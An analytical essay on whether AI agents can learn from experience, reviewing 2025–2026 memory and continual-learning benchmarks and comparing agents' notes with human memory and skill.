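*A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues divided human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The memory tests include asking the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a story draft it read the day before, or a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week.

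This judgment covered models from 2023 and 2025 and a particular kind of memory. An agent with a good notes file could answer some of those questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues count retrieval as a workaround that hides the lack of a real, updatable memory. That is a reasonable way to define human-like intelligence, though an employer may not care whether an answer came from the weights or from a file. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected that closing most of the remaining gaps would take only ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who was also one of the researchers working with Hendrycks, gave even odds of a total score of 95% or more by the end of 2028.

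Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, tested whether agents could build up an understanding of something unfamiliar. Their three games have hidden rules that a player has to work out by experiment:

- In a grid of letters, each letter changes the player's score or energy in a particular way. One of them adds two points if the total number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise takes one away.
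- In a sequence game, five fixed rules transform strings of letters.
- In a genetics laboratory, the player breeds alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene instead of two.

Agents could write notes, look them up and run code. The best of five models from mid-2025 averaged 14.3 points out of 100, while 33 people averaged 26.5. The human average is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how many people played each game. People averaged 25.9 and 24.3 on two of the games and 47.5 on the genetics game, which gives 26.5 overall only if about two of the 33 played the genetics game. Weighting the three games equally would raise the human average to nearly 33. In either case, people also missed most of the rules.

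To find out whether length was the problem, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in the grid game for one model, GLM-4.5:

| Hidden rules | Share of the rules found | Rules found per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

They concluded that sustaining reasoning over a long game was the main difficulty. But the last column, which multiplies the first two, suggests that longer games didn't reduce the number of rules the agent found. It found about as many in a game with five rules as in a game with two, although it used more tool calls. It failed to turn the extra work into further discoveries, which a person who was building up an understanding should be able to do.

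The game records also show that agents often settled on an early idea and kept repeating the same kind of experiment. In the genetics game, DeepSeek-V3 crossed blue organisms with white ones for dozens of steps and wrote nearly the same note each time. Clearing the context when it was nearly full and having the agent reread its notes helped more than allowing more steps, probably because it removed a long record of repeated behavior.

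### How much experience helped in 2026

Newer tests compare an agent that keeps its experience with an identical agent that starts fresh on every problem. This matters because a strong agent can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

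An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, from forecasting disease outbreaks to playing poker, and each contains patterns that no model could know in advance. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Two of the models show how the form of memory affects the gain:

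| How the agent keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in the context window | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval from a store | 20.2% | Not tested |
| Automatic summaries, in a coding scaffold | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it goes | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The 25.4% gain was the highest of any system. Many of these figures are uncertain by several points, so the smaller differences mean little. But the plain record did at least as well as anything more elaborate, and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse with notes. Agents learned a lot about predicting sales and very little about poker or an unfamiliar codebase.

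Halfway through the database task, some tables get new names and formats. Agents often kept relying on what they had learned earlier, even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The agent in the laboratory could make the same mistake after the technician replaces the lamp.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a similar comparison on research-like work. Agents had half an hour for each of a series of related machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use. One copy kept its files and its whole session from problem to problem, and the other began each time with nothing. The speed measure in this table is the average, over the half hour, of the best result so far, so an early good result counts for more:

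| Agent | Final score without experience | Change in speed measure | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly finished with better results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by 24 points on average, but by the end they led by only about one. Nearly all of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from a better first solution. After that, the experienced agents were no better at improving their solutions. Most of these comparisons use only one pair of runs each, so small differences in the final score may be due to chance.

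Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of written lessons alone. After each problem, an agent wrote "insight cards" stating its claims, evidence and confidence, and when the advice might fail. A new agent then received either the relevant cards or cards from unrelated work. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but slowed their progress overall. The effects were reversed for the fourth model, Sonnet 4.6. For two of the models, unrelated cards raised the final score about as much as relevant ones, so the benefit may not have come from the specific lessons. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

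*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic work, with 120 tasks of five levels each, written by more than 50 professionals. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an older processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team has missed, tests them, adapts them to the old design, checks the security fixes and writes a notice to customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and it keeps its memories and skills from one task to another. Even with feedback and a second try, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, passed 47.7% of levels and completed 28 tasks.

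Those figures don't show whether the agent learned. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later levels it reached. Later levels have more requirements, which hides any learning. But the tasks in which the agent got that far were probably easier for it, which could look like learning. To measure learning, the researchers would need to compare the agent with a copy that starts each task without its memories. The scaffold evidently matters a lot. The same six models passed 28% of levels with one open scaffold and 17% with another, although the two scaffolds differ in more than memory.

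### Are notes and new models enough?

Some people think agents won't need to learn on the job if they keep good notes and developers keep releasing better models. Six models in turn led Epoch AI's capability index between November 2025 and June 2026, about one every six weeks. At that rate, two better models would come out during a three-month project, and each could start from the same notes. Training that adjusts one model's weights for a job doesn't carry over so easily, because a new model has different weights and the developer has to repeat the training.

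Qin and colleagues' results give this view some support. The two agents that scored best without experience did not improve their final scores when given it, so a better model may replace some experience. But these were standard machine learning problems, which appear constantly in models' training. A better model might identify a possible machine fault sooner, but without experience it still couldn't predict that this machine reads 8% too high before it warms up.

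Patel, however, argues that notes can't pass on a practiced skill. For example, an experienced technician may see at once that a curve looks wrong without being able to give a rule for it.

The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues offers an indirect test. Notes preserved about two fifths of the gain GPT-5.4 got from the full record, and about seven tenths of Sonnet 4.6's gain, so the notes left out something useful. If the missing part were impossible to write down, both models should have lost about the same share. The difference suggests that some of the loss came from poor note-taking, which training could improve, although the figures are very uncertain.

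Notes can also include data. The agent could save 50 curves from faulty machines next to 50 normal ones and show them to each new session, since models can pick up patterns from examples without a stated rule. That would preserve part of the technician's skill at spotting faults. But examples may not do everything practice does, because even with the full record in view, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

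Some companies are trying to help models learn on the job by retraining them. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, collects feedback on how an open model does at a customer's work and uses it to retrain the model automatically. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's founders compare today's models to brilliant graduate students in their first job and say the economy places more value on people with 30 years of experience. Investors value the company at $300 million, which shows there is demand but doesn't establish that the method produces skill close to what a person gains in 30 years.

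For now, notes seem most likely to be enough for jobs where local knowledge is mostly facts, and least likely for jobs that depend on judgment gained through experience with one place or one set of customers. Most long projects need both the facts and the judgment.

### People forget too

People also lose most details. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported relearning lists of nonsense syllables he had once memorized. After a day his earlier study saved him only about a third of the work, and after a month about a fifth. Meaningful facts last longer, but a researcher in week nine might well have forgotten whether the machine read 8% or 5% too high. Memory is biased too. Darwin made it a rule to write down immediately any fact that went against his theories, because he found that he forgot those more easily than the facts that supported them.

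Laboratories keep notebooks, so the fair comparison is between a person with a notebook and an agent with files. The agent can search three months of records in seconds and share its files with a thousand copies of itself at once, while a technician who leaves takes most of their skill with them. The person's advantage is that they can forget the figure and still remember the lesson. Someone who spent a frustrating week on that machine will probably feel uneasy about its readings in week nine, which gives them a reason to check the notebook.

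Nobody has measured how large this advantage is. The 2026 tests compare AI systems with one another, so they don't show whether a person would achieve a quarter of the possible improvement on those tasks or nearly all of it. A laboratory could measure the advantage by giving the same notebook and the suspicious 7% result to a new researcher and a fresh agent in week nine, then comparing them with a researcher and an agent who had worked on the project since week one. The difference between the newcomer and the veteran in each pair would measure how much of the veteran's experience was not recorded in the notebook.
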